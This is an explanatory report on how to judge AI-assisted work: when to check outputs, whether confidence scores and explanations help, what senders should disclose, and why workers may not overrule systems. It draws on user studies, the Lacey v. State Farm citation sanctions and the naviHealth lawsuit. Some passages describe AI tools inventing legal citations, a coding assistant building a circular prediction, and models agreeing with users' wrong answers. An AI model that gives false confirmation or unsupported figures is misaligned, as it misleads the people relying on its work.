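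The rule leads to bad decisions if she uses the model's average error rate for p. Suppose the report has 100 figures and 1.5% of them are wrong on average, which is below the break-even point, so she would check none. But suppose 90 are simple figures with an error rate of 0.5%, and ten are calculations with an error rate of 10.5%. Checking a simple figure prevents an expected £8 of losses, while checking a calculation prevents £168. Checking only the ten calculations would cost £300 and prevent an expected £1,680 of losses.

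The rule also leaves out correct figures that the checker makes wrong. If he does this to a share f of them, and each costs as much as a missed error, we subtract (1 − p) · f · L from the value of the check. With p = 5% and f = 2%, the check is worth £42 after subtracting £38, which is still more than the £30 it costs. With f = 3%, it is worth only £23, so it is no longer worth making.

### Where the rule misleads

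Often nobody knows p. If the analyst has looked up 12 growth figures from this model and found them all correct, a model with a 22% error rate would still produce a run that good one time in 20. By the same standard, she would need about 160 correct figures in a row to conclude that the error rate is below the break-even point, and few people have a record that long for one kind of figure.

A check can also help her estimate p, a benefit the rule leaves out. Even if the first few checks aren't worth doing for the errors they catch, they may show whether she can skip hundreds of later ones. This is a good reason to check a random sample of outputs when, under the rule, checking each one isn't worthwhile. Sampling is even more valuable when errors repeat. If the model misreads the same table heading in forty reports, one check can uncover all forty mistakes.

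Rare but severe losses cause a different problem. If an error in a figure would cost £5 million and the chance of one is one in 10,000, a check is worth £400. If the chance is one in a million, the check is worth £4. The decision depends on which probability is right, and the analyst can't establish that from any record she is likely to have. The rule also treats a large loss as equivalent to many small ones that add up to the same amount. A firm that would not survive losing £5 million has reason to pay for checks that cost more than they save on average.

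Finally, the rule compares checking an output with using it unchecked, and sometimes the analyst should do neither. Suppose half of the model's sales forecasts are wrong, but a check would catch only 2% of the errors because nobody at the firm knows how to judge a forecast. The check is worth 0.5 × 0.02 × 2,000 = £20, so under the rule she would skip it. But using an unchecked forecast has an expected loss of £1,000. She should look for a better way to check, or leave the forecast out.

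### Do confidence scores help?

A confidence score could supply the missing p for a single output if it separated right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 figures are wrong, and the software marks 100 as uncertain. If 40 of the wrong figures are marked, 40% of the marked figures are wrong, compared with only 1.1% of the others. With the costs above, the colleague should check the marked figures and can leave the rest. If only five of the wrong figures are marked, 5% of both groups are wrong, and the marks don't help him choose which figures to check.

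An AI's confidence score can separate right answers from wrong ones even when its literal value is misleading. *Learning to Trust* (2026), an experiment on whether people learn to read AI confidence from feedback, included a condition in which the AI was usually right when its confidence was low. An ideal observer who knew this could tell right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time. People at work rarely get such clean scores, or immediate feedback on each one.

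In practice, a model's confidence scores may fail just when people need them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one part of the game, each team answered on its own, saw suggestions from two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. When the people and the AI disagreed, choosing by the model's confidence was little better than guessing. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One system suggested carbon with 93% confidence, and the other suggested nitrogen, the right answer, with 87%.

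The scores may still have been useful overall. On easy questions people and AI tend to agree, and high confidence there may well go with right answers. The questions they disagree on are harder, and a score that only separates easy questions from hard ones doesn't help with those. The teams still did better than either the people or the AI alone, so they must have had other ways to judge the suggestions.

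Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that more detailed scores did not solve the problem. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, with answers that GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, had produced in advance. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the other three saw it for the whole answer, for each reasoning step, or for individual words.

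| Uncertainty shown for | Correct final answers | Agreement with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.7% | 67.4% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% | 4.09 |
| Each reasoning step | 64.6% | 66.9% | 3.96 |
| Individual words | 64.8% | 73.0% | 4.16 |

None of the displays made a statistically significant difference to how many answers people got right. Word-level uncertainty made people agree with the AI more, by about six percentage points whether it was right or wrong. People who saw uncertainty for each step searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% without it. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that this display was clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. If so, people were relying on numbers from the same model that produced the answer.

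The researchers used uncertainty estimates of kinds common today, and did not select questions on which the estimates were good. They suspect the estimates were overconfident, so better ones might have helped. The results are a fair guide to the scores people actually see, but they provide little evidence about what a well-designed score could do.

### Do explanations help?

An explanation can point the reader to evidence or simply make an answer sound reasonable. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared these effects in a task much like the colleague's. Participants judged whether details that an AI had extracted from science articles were correct, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had made about 30% of the details wrong by asking a model for plausible but false answers. One group had the full article, another had the three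 passages that best matched the answer, and the third had a language model's explanation of the answer.

Both the passages and the explanations made checking faster. People with the passages judged the answers about as well as people with the full article, but people with the explanations accepted more answers and were less likely to notice errors. This may be worse for complex answers, though the evidence is preliminary, and the researchers suggest going to the full source for those.

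The explanations were at a disadvantage because the prompt told the model to justify every answer, including the false ones, though it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead. A prompt for evidence on both sides might have done less damage. But a colleague who asks a model why it wrote 7% is also asking for a justification, so the condition is fairly realistic.

In the trivia tournaments, Gor and colleagues found that teams dropped wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues in the question, which players could compare with the question itself. But players trusted explanations for features such as quotations and a surface resemblance to the question, while different features, such as coherent reasoning, predicted a right answer.

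Explanations can also change how sure people feel without improving their decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw an AI's prediction, and then its explanation. Their confidence stayed about the same after the prediction and rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation, but it did not make them more accurate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), by contrast, found no effect of explanations on confidence. People in that study were more confident when the AI's advice was correct, but the AI's displayed certainty had a larger effect on them. Neither study is a reason to treat a reader's confidence as evidence that the output is right.

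### Does the wording of uncertainty matter?

Readers of a report usually see words such as "probably" instead of a score. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, an earlier experiment found that "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a model when it was wrong, and that "there is an uncertainty, but..." had a smaller effect, possibly because the first phrase sounds like a person admitting doubt, while the second sounds like a disclaimer and is easy to ignore.

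*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which stated uncertainty reduced people's reliance on a system. But relying less on everything doesn't help a colleague tell wrong figures from right ones. Stated uncertainty helps with that only if it appears more often on the wrong figures, and whether it does depends on the model.

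*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work showing that language models hedge little because they are biased towards sounding helpful and decisive. In a 2023 study it also cites, models' stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations. If nearly every output carries 94%, the colleague can't use that number to decide which to check. These findings may not hold for newer models, and the paper also describes a training method that improved hedging.

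### Trust and the quality of finished work

Most of these experiments used short questions with known answers. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, studied something closer to the colleague's job. They gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to complete a data-analysis task from a real hiring process. All used the same coding assistant, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five were data scientists, and the others were designers, product managers and software engineers.

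The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, using a dataset that doesn't record who left. The task description mentioned this gap. If a user pasted in only the description, the assistant tended to invent a "left the company" label from some of the data and then predict the label from the same data. The apparent accuracy of over 90% was meaningless because the prediction was circular.

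Before starting, participants rated how far they trusted AI with data-science tasks and how comfortable they were delegating to it. Those who scored higher were more confident in their output (a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match), more engaged (0.62) and more satisfied with the AI (0.53). But graders did not find their work significantly more complete or more valid. If the analyst's colleague trusts the model and feels good about the report, she learns something about his experience of the work but very little about whether the 7% is right.

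Fifteen participants submitted a trained model, and 11 of those models contained the circular prediction. None of those 11 people noticed, although four had relatively high data-science expertise. Two participants asked the AI to check its own work and produced complete notebooks, but neither found the error. Only two people in the study noticed or deliberately avoided it, and both were expert data scientists. Expertise probably helps, but it doesn't guarantee that someone will catch this kind of mistake.

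With 20 people from one company, the study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and quality. The researchers also chose a task on which they knew the AI would make this mistake, so 11 out of 15 is not an estimate of how often AI-assisted analyses are wrong. They describe their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. Still, the people who made the error did not know it was there, which is worrying for anyone who plans to judge work by how confident its author is.

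### What the output should disclose

The experiments suggest that a reader gains more from a pointer to evidence than from a general statement of confidence or an argument that the answer is right. A useful draft would therefore show which figures the model took from a source, which it calculated or inferred, and which it compared with anything else. For the 7%, it could name the two tables the revenue came from and note that the calculation assumes both years had 52 weeks and that the model did not have the audited accounts. The colleague would then know to open the accounts and count the weeks, which he would not know from "high confidence" alone.

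The draft should also make disagreement plain. If the colleague's instructions mention 9% growth but the accounts show 7%, a model that silently used either figure would hide a discrepancy he needs to resolve. Agreement can be harmful too. In the tournaments, when one AI teammate repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. A model that tends to go along with its user would often give this kind of false confirmation.

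The model writes these disclosures, so they can be wrong like any of its other output. A software log showing that the model opened the audited accounts is stronger evidence than the line "compared with the audited accounts" in the draft, though even the log doesn't show that the model read the right row.

### Developers' stated aims

Some developers publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. *Claude's Constitution* sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models, and the company uses it in training. Anthropic wants Claude to hold high standards of honesty. It also wants people's trust in AI to be sensitive to whether the AI is reliable, which is close to the condition that Jacovi and his co-authors set for warranted trust. And it wants Claude to treat the outputs of other AI agents as information, not as commands. So if several agents work on one report and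 the first writes "figures verified, no need to recheck", the second should weigh that as a claim that might be false.

The 2025 editions of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, take a similar position on the last point, giving no authority by default to instructions inside quoted text, files or tool outputs. They also rank possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. By this ranking, a model that hedges everything does worse than one that hedges only its mistakes, and the colleague needs the second kind to decide what to check.

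Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good judgement to imposing strict rules, although it grants that rules make violations easier to identify. OpenAI's ranking is closer to a rule, and an outsider could test a model against it by grading the model's answers and noting which ones it hedged.

Neither document is evidence that a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic writes that training is difficult and that Claude might not always live up to the constitution, and it promises to report departures in documents such as the system cards that accompany its models. Ma and colleagues studied people working with one of Anthropic's models, and most of the analyses those people built contained a serious hidden error. This doesn't show that the model broke any of these norms, because the study tested people's work with the model rather than the model's honesty, and an entirely honest model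 could still fail to detect its own mistake.

The colleague can test on his own work whether the model follows the norm that matters most to him, which is marking uncertain figures as uncertain. He can look up a few hundred past figures and count the errors separately for those the model marked and those it didn't. If the unmarked figures are wrong nearly as often as the marked ones, he should ignore the marks when deciding what to check, whatever the developer intended.

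## Judging how a colleague checked the AI's output

The analyst now has ways to judge the model, but all she knows about her colleague's checking is his note saying that he did it. He could have written that after recalculating every growth rate from the accounts, or after only reading the draft and finding that it sounded right. She needs to ask what he did rather than whether he is sure, because he would probably say he was sure in both cases.

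### Five questions for the sender

She can ask five questions, and asking them in order saves time. If the model only corrected his grammar, she can treat the report as his own work and skip most of the other questions.

| Question | Poor answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the tool do? | "I used AI a bit." | "It picked the figures, calculated the growth rates and wrote the first draft. I rewrote the summary." |
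| What did you check, and against which source? | "I went through it and it looks right." | "I recalculated the ten growth rates from the audited accounts." |
| What haven't you checked? | "Nothing, as far as I know." | "Most of the figures it copied, including the market shares on page 9." |
| Could you have judged this without the tool? | "The model is very good at this." | "The growth rates, yes. The sales forecast, no, because I've never built one." |
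| Who answers for it if it's wrong? | "The AI must have got that from somewhere." | "I do, except for the forecast, which nobody has reviewed." |

A poor answer can still be honest. "It looks right" may accurately describe everything he did, but she can't use it to estimate any of the quantities in the formula for residual error. If he tells her what he has and hasn't checked, she knows c, the share of outputs he checked. If he also tells her which source he used, she can better estimate d, the chance that a check finds an error. He could discover that the model misread a table by comparing its output with the audited accounts, but not by comparing it with the model's own summary of them.

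His ability also affects d. If he has never built a sales forecast, he can confirm that the forecast is neatly laid out and that its totals add up, but not whether it is any good. If he tells her he can't judge it, she knows to find someone else to review that page.

The parts he checked may still be more likely to contain errors than the parts he didn't. In the invented report from the last section, 90 simple figures had an error rate of 0.5% and ten calculations had an error rate of 10.5%. If he checks only the calculations, and finds and fixes 80% of their errors, each calculation still has a 2.1% chance of being wrong, about four times the chance for a simple figure he didn't check. So she also needs to know what kind of figure he checked, which is why it helps to start with what the tool did.

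### What recipients expect

These questions closely follow what Microsoft employees said they wanted from each other. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, interviewed 22 people at the company and then surveyed 1,534 more in July and August 2026. One optional question asked what respondents considered good and bad practice when a co-worker uses AI on work that reaches them. The researchers could classify 991 of the answers, which they sorted into 15 expectations under four themes. The table gives the share of those 991 people who raised each of the most relevant expectations.

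| Theme | Expectation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What senders owe before sharing | Read and verify the work | 63.6% |
| | Be able to judge it and explain it | 21.8% |
| | Challenge the model instead of accepting its answer | 16.6% |
| | Keep a person accountable for a check that fits the stakes | 8.8% |
| What they should declare | Say that AI was involved, and how much | 11.9% |
| | Say what they checked | 4.8% |
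| The cost of skipping these duties | Don't leave the reader to do the work you skipped | 18.9% |
| | Don't leave the reader searching for signs of human review | 15.0% |
| | Don't use "please verify" as a substitute for checking | 1.4% |
| What they need before using AI at all | Fit the work to its project and audience | 9.7% |
| | Don't automate personal messages or use AI to rank co-workers | 5.9% |

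People wrote these answers in their own words and could raise several points, so the shares show what came to mind, not how many people would agree if asked. Only 48 people said senders should state what they had checked, which is the information the analyst most needs. Many of the 630 who wanted senders to verify their work would presumably also like to be told about the verification, but they didn't say so.

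Respondents also disagreed about disclosure. Fifty (5.0%) saw no need for a special announcement, or thought the real lapse was failing to use AI. One said everyone put their work through AI because the company told them to.

Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed only employees of Microsoft, an unusual company for this purpose. It sells AI tools, about 70% of the respondents used AI several times a day, and software engineers were the largest group. Expectations could easily differ in a hospital or a small accounting firm. Six of the nine researchers worked at Microsoft and two more were interns there. The researchers invited 20,000 employees and got 2,146 responses, so people with strong feelings about careless colleagues may be overrepresented. The study covers only what people say they want from senders, so it can't show how often senders do it or whether the work contains fewer errors when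 they do.

### Second AI passes and "please verify"

Some respondents did not count a second AI pass as a check. One complained of colleagues who don't review code themselves and "just do a generic AI review which I could have done myself." Another had written a document, which a co-worker summarised with AI before asking them whether the summary was correct. In both cases the sender added nothing that the recipient couldn't have got from the tool. If a second AI pass is the only check, nobody can explain the result, and, as shown earlier, the same model is likely to repeat its consistent mistakes.

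This seems too strict as a general rule. A second model that compares every figure with the accounts may well find errors the colleague would miss. If it does, he should use it, but he shouldn't describe the model's comparison as his own checking. A good answer to the analyst's question about what he checked is "Another model compared all 100 figures with the accounts, and I looked up the four it questioned."

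The researchers followed this practice themselves. Two of them first coded the interviews by hand, and then three models from different companies applied the same codes. In their report, the researchers name the models and explain that two researchers reviewed every code the models assigned before accepting it, so a reader who distrusts AI coding at least knows which models were used and how their output was checked.

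Fourteen people objected to the label "please verify" on AI-generated work. One felt that colleagues who used it were passing the job of checking to the recipient. The label suggests that nobody has checked anything, which is better for the analyst than a false impression of care. But it doesn't indicate where errors are likely, and it leaves her with all the checking.

A warning can be reasonable if the sender is specific. Respondents accepted rough AI output when the sender made its status clear. One suggested a note saying that the work is a prototype built with AI, asking for opinions, and promising to validate particular parts before the next version. The colleague could likewise tell the analyst that he can't judge the sales forecast and ask whether someone on her team can, so that it reaches a person able to check it. But if he sends the whole report with "AI-generated, please verify",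 he is avoiding checks he could have done himself.

### How much bad work reaches colleagues?

One respondent called it disrespectful when a co-worker "makes me do more work understanding what they're sending than they spent creating it." Some evidence suggests this is common. In a survey that Choudhuri and colleagues cite, 38% of US desk workers said they had received "workslop" (low-quality AI-generated work) and estimated spending 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. If the estimate applies to the people who received it, a firm with 100 desk workers would lose about 130 hours a month.

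Choudhuri and colleagues report this figure in one sentence, without the survey's sample size or sponsor. Readers should find out who paid for the survey before relying on it, since a company that sells training or software for this problem benefits from a large number. Recipients also had to guess which work came from an AI. They may have blamed AI for some bad writing by people, and they can't have counted unchecked AI work that looked fine.

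### Why the checking is hard to see

Before language models, careless colleagues tended to write careless prose, so a clear and orderly report was some evidence of effort. A model writes clearly whether or not anyone has checked its figures. One Microsoft respondent described polished drafts whose confident tone hid that nobody had looked at the specifics.

Without other evidence, recipients look for traces of AI in the text. Of the 149 people who raised this point, 76 mentioned stock phrases or formatting, such as long dashes, which they took to mean that nobody had reviewed the text. These traces are poor evidence of whether the colleague checked the 7% figure. The colleague might have looked up every figure in the accounts and left the model's prose alone, or removed the dashes without opening the accounts. Some respondents thought that good use of AI should leave no trace. If senders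 follow that advice, readers lose even the weak evidence that style gave them.

The sender often doesn't mention the tool either. Choudhuri and colleagues cite research by Hwang and others in which workers did little to disclose their AI use because they assumed their clients could tell, although the clients wanted to be told.

### What disclosure costs the sender

Senders may also not mention using AI because disclosing it makes people trust them less. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, report 13 experiments comparing people and organisations that disclosed using AI with others that didn't. The experiments covered supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts and investment funds, among others, and tasks ranging from communication to analysis and art. A general aversion to algorithms didn't fully explain the loss of trust.

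Students' trust fell by 16% when they learned that a professor had graded with AI, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Schilke and Reimann found that the loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it didn't disappear. It also held when disclosure was mandatory and when the disclosure was worded differently. The researchers attribute it to people seeing AI use as less legitimate, which roughly means that it departs from how they think someone in that role should work.

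Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty For Using AI*, found a similar penalty in four experiments with 4,439 participants. Their earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), describes three studies. In one, employees expected to seem lazier, less diligent and less competent if they got help from AI than if they got it from another source. In another, evaluators did judge AI users more harshly on all three traits than people who had other help or none. The last was a hiring task designed to give participants a reason to choose the candidate they thought best. Participants who didn't use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate.

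A human contribution doesn't seem to remove the penalty. In an experiment with 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found a penalty for messages a person wrote with AI assistance as well as for messages written wholly by AI.

The experiments measured changes in trust but did not count errors in the work, so they don't show that people were wrong to lower their trust. People may have been prejudiced against those who use AI, or they may have sensibly guessed that AI-assisted work is less carefully checked. The drop in trust may be different between colleagues who know each other well, and it could shrink as AI use becomes ordinary. Schilke and Reimann say it's unclear whether the penalty will last.

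### The incentive to stay silent

In University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, the researchers say that people lose even more trust when someone else exposes their AI use than when they disclose it themselves. Long (2025), in *The disclosure dilemma*, found a related trade-off with 1,500 people who read public health messages. Disclosing AI use at the start made the message less credible, while revealing it afterwards damaged trust in the source.

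The colleague's choice then depends on how likely he is to be found out. Let D be the trust he loses by disclosing, X the larger amount he loses if someone exposes him, and q the chance of exposure. If he cares only about his reputation, he does better by staying silent when

q · X < D.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colleague loses 15 points of trust if he discloses his AI use and 30 if he hides it and is found out. Staying silent then loses him less trust on average as long as the chance of being found out is below 50%, and in most offices it is probably far lower. Long's readers did not suspect AI in professional-quality messages that had no obvious faults.

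According to the Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, which describes the work of Reif and colleagues, the penalty can lead employees to hide their AI use. The incentive to hide it is probably strongest for people who check well, because they remove the invented sources and absurd figures that often reveal AI use. Some of the best AI-assisted work may therefore arrive without any mention of AI, so the analyst can't treat silence as evidence of either careful or careless checking.

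Correcting a mistake openly may also count against him, as it did against the advisors in the course-planning experiment by Kim and colleagues. If the analyst reacts the same way when he says "I fixed two growth rates", he will soon stop telling her about his corrections.

She can reduce the problem a little by asking the same five questions about every report, whether or not she suspects AI. That makes the questions routine, and he doesn't have to volunteer anything that might look like a confession. She also shouldn't mark him down for honest answers. This probably won't remove the penalty, since it persisted under mandatory disclosure, but his answers will give her something better to judge him by than the fact that he used AI.

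### *Lacey v. State Farm*

In 2025, two American law firms submitted a brief with false citations without anyone asking these questions. The firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, jointly represented Jackie Lacey in an insurance dispute with State Farm. They sent the brief to Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle disputes over evidence. His order (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025), which has the lawyers' sworn statements attached, is an unusually clear record of who relied on whom.

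On 9 April, a partner at Ellis George emailed an outline of the brief to a partner and an associate at K&L Gates. He was busy preparing for a trial and had researched the outline partly with Google Gemini and two AI tools made for lawyers, CoCounsel and Westlaw's. He didn't tell the others he had used AI, and they didn't ask. The associate wrote the draft and verified the cases he had found himself, but not the ones in the outline. He had once worked at Ellis George, knew its standards, and believed someone there had already checked those cases.

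The K&L Gates partner read the draft and commented on its general approach without looking up the citations. He presumed that Ellis George would check them, because it had agreed to finalise and file the brief. The Ellis George partner assumed that the people drafting the brief had already checked them. Nobody had checked the citations, and each of the three lawyers was relying on someone else to do it.

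About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Wilner found the authorities persuasive, or at least intriguing, and looked them up to learn more. He couldn't verify two of them and told the lawyers the same afternoon. About two hours later they filed a new version that fixed those two but left in around half a dozen other AI errors. Wilner thought this second filing was perhaps the worst part of the affair. The K&L Gates partner said he had been confident that the problem was most likely limited to the citations Wilner had identified. But the false citations came from the outline, so one invented case should have led the team to recheck everything else in it.

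He concluded that the lawyers' conduct, taken together, was "tantamount to bad faith". He struck the briefs, denied Lacey access to the documents she had been seeking, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. Of this, $26,100 covered his fees for time spent on the problem and $5,000 went towards State Farm's legal costs. He did not penalise any lawyer individually. Lacey paid nothing, but she lost the motion through no fault of her own.

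K&L Gates had a strict policy that blocked its lawyers from using AI tools without specific training, and none of those on the brief had access to them. The policy may have worked well for research done inside the firm, but it couldn't catch false citations emailed from another firm. The Ellis George partner knew of his professional body's guidance on AI and understood that he had to double-check his sources. According to his firm, he had told the others that his notes were "not intended to be a guide". That warning was no more helpful than "please verify", because it left out that the citations came from AI and that nobody had looked them up.

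The K&L Gates lawyers had reason to trust their colleague, because they had years of good experience with him. One person interviewed at Microsoft described the same habit, saying that once you realise a co-worker is extremely good, you trust them. But that experience is evidence about cases he found and read himself, and much weaker evidence about cases an AI tool found for him. His colleagues didn't know about the tool, so they couldn't tell that they were now relying on cases it had found.

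The lawyers argued that the brief's legal claims were correct even where the citations were wrong. Wilner called this a weak defence, and it would be equally weak for the analyst's report. If the 7% is right but the cited table doesn't exist, she can't confirm the figure from the report.

The account depends on statements by lawyers who were trying to avoid punishment, although Wilner said he had no reason to doubt them. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that three experienced lawyers, all able to look up a case, can fail to do so when each thinks another has. Anyone asking who answers for the work therefore needs a name for each check. Ellis George had taken responsibility for filing the brief, but the citations still went unchecked.

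### A handoff note

If the email of 9 April had said that some citations came from AI tools and that nobody had looked them up, the associate would have known which cases to check. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest sending AI-supported work with a short summary of who is accountable, what AI contributed, what was checked and by whom, what is unresolved, and what the recipient should do next. They add that an AI could draft the summary from the history of the work for the sender to confirm and complete. That would save time, but the sender should write the statements about checking himself, because he may approve an AI's draft of them as carelessly as he might have approved the report.

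A sender can lie in a note like this, but a specific claim is easier to test than "all checked". The analyst can recalculate one growth rate in a few minutes and see whether it agrees. She can also see from the note how little some checks prove. In the invented example below, the colleague looks up a random 15 of the 90 copied figures and finds no errors. Even if 15 of the 90 were wrong, he would have about a one in 20 chance of finding none.

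> The model drafted this report, picked the figures and did the calculations. I rewrote the summary on page 1. I recalculated all ten growth rates from the audited accounts and corrected two. The 7% on page 3 is right. It compares total revenue for the last two financial years, both of which had 52 weeks. I also checked 15 of the 90 copied figures, chosen at random, against their sources and found no errors. I haven't checked the other 75, which include the competitors' market shares on page 9. I can't judge the sales forecast on page 11, and nobody else has reviewed it, so I'd leave it out of your recommendation unless someone who builds forecasts reviews it first. I answer for everything except the forecast. I'm at my desk until five if you find a problem.

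## Checking whether workers may overrule the system

The colleague's checking protects the analyst only if he can act on what he finds. He says in his note that he corrected two growth rates, but she can't conclude from this that he corrects every error he finds. If his managers count how often staff change the model's figures and ask them to explain each change, he might have corrected the two errors he could prove and left a third figure alone because he only thought it was wrong.

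### Formal and practical authority

A worker has formal authority to override a system if the organisation's rules allow it, and practical authority if they can do so without suffering for it. A written policy is good evidence of formal authority but weak evidence of practical authority. To judge practical authority, the analyst needs to know what happens at the firm after someone changes one of the system's figures.

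If a manager has to approve each change to the model's figures, the colleague must find the manager, make his case and wait for an answer, perhaps with a deadline close. He can accept a figure without doing any of this. Approval can also help him, though, because a manager who agreed to a change shares the blame if it turns out to be wrong.

The colleague may also have to give a written reason for overruling the model. This helps the analyst, who can judge whether the reason makes sense. But if the firm requires a reason only when he disagrees with the model, he has to write a paragraph to disagree and only click to agree. If his appraisal also includes the number of times he overrode the model, even a correct override counts against him.

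A worker is also often blamed more for wrongly overruling the model than for passing on its mistakes. If he changes a correct 7% to 9%, the mistake is plainly his, whereas he can excuse passing on a wrong 7% by saying that the model produced it and that everyone at the firm uses it.

### When is it worth overruling the system?

Let p be the worker's estimate of the chance that the system is wrong in this case. Let B be the blame he expects for a wrong override, F the blame for wrongly following the system, and K a fixed penalty for any override, right or wrong. K could be a mark on his record or the time he spends getting approval. Assume for now that he cares only about avoiding blame and the penalty, and that overriding is the right choice whenever the system is wrong.

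If he follows the system, his expected cost is p·F. If he overrides it, he pays K for certain and risks B if the system was right, so his expected cost is (1 − p)·B + K. Overriding costs him less when

(1 − p)·B + K < p·F,

which rearranges to

p > (B + K) / (B + F).

The table gives the threshold for some invented values.

| Blame for a wrong override (B) | Blame for wrongly following (F) | Penalty for any override (K) | How sure he must be that the system is wrong |
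|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | More than 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | More than 75% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | More than 87.5% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | More than 100%, so he never overrides |

The last row is an example of a general result. If K is at least as large as F, he never gains by overriding, however sure he is. Even when he knows the system is wrong, he loses F by following it and K by overriding it. B doesn't matter then, because he runs no risk of a wrong override. A firm could therefore promise never to blame anyone for an honest mistake and still stop every override by making the paperwork unpleasant enough.

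K doesn't have to be large to do this, because F is often small. Suppose a worker gets 1 unit of blame for either mistake once someone discovers it. His manager sees every wrong override, but only 20% of the errors he passes on come to light, so his expected blame is B = 1 for a wrong override and F = 0.2 for an error he passes on. Even if K is zero, he must be more than 83% sure the system is wrong before he overrides it. If K is 0.2, he has no reason to override at all.

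Most people also care whether they do the job well. Let H be how much a wrong outcome weighs on the worker's conscience, however it came about. Adding H to both B and F gives a threshold of (B + H + K) / (B + F + 2H). In the last row of the table, a worker with H = 0 would never override, but one with H = 2 would do so when he was more than 75% sure. With H = 10, the threshold falls to about 58%. Conscientious staff can therefore partly make up for bad incentives, but they bear the penalties for doing so.

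### How penalties let errors through

In the example of the weak model with good checking, the colleague doubted 98 of the 1,000 figures, and 80 of those were wrong. A figure he doubts therefore has about an 82% chance of being wrong. Suppose he knows this but can't tell his stronger doubts from his weaker ones.

If B is 3, F is 1 and there is no fixed penalty, his threshold is 75%. He acts on all 98 doubts, and 3.8% of the delivered figures are wrong. If the firm adds a penalty of 0.5 for each override, his threshold rises to 87.5% and he acts on none of the doubts. Then 10% of the delivered figures are wrong, the same share as if he had not opened the accounts.

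The worker's beliefs about the model are the same in both cases, and they are well calibrated. So a worker can know how often a system is wrong and still follow every recommendation. Training him to judge the model better would waste money here, because poor judgement isn't what stops him from overruling it.

More realistically, some of his doubts are stronger than others, and he acts on the strongest. Suppose he acts on a quarter of them, so a falls from 1 to 0.25 in the formula for residual error:

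0.10 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.25) + 0.90 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 8.45%.

He corrects 20 errors instead of 80, and the residual error rises from 3.8% to 8.45%. The 8.45% estimate is a little too high, because the formula assumes that his strong doubts are no more accurate than his weak ones. But even if every doubt he acted on were right, 7.55% of the figures would still be wrong.

### naviHealth and nH Predict

A lawsuit in Minnesota concerns a workplace where workers' formal authority to overrule software may have differed from their authority in practice. The company naviHealth reviews care for Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. UnitedHealth Group, whose insurance arm sells these plans, has used naviHealth since 2019 and bought it in 2020. The care naviHealth reviews includes stays in skilled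 nursing facilities, where patients get nursing and therapy after leaving hospital. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay.

The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) describes the tool as comparing a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients. The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, the insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

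The allegations about staff come largely from an investigation by STAT, a health news outlet. STAT reported that managers set a goal of keeping stays within 3% of the length the tool projected, then tightened it to 1% for 2023. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* notes that STAT based its account of the 1% goal on internal documents. The complaint cites STAT in alleging that the company disciplined and fired employees who deviated from the projections, whether or not the patient needed more care.

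A 1% target would leave very little room for judgement. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so if the target applied to each patient, a single extra day would miss it. If it applied to the average of a caseload, staff would have more freedom, but still not much. In an invented caseload of 50 patients with projected stays of 20 days each, or 1,000 days in total, a 3% target would allow 30 extra days in total and a 1% target would allow ten. One patient who needed two more weeks would exceed the 1% allowance unless other patients left early.

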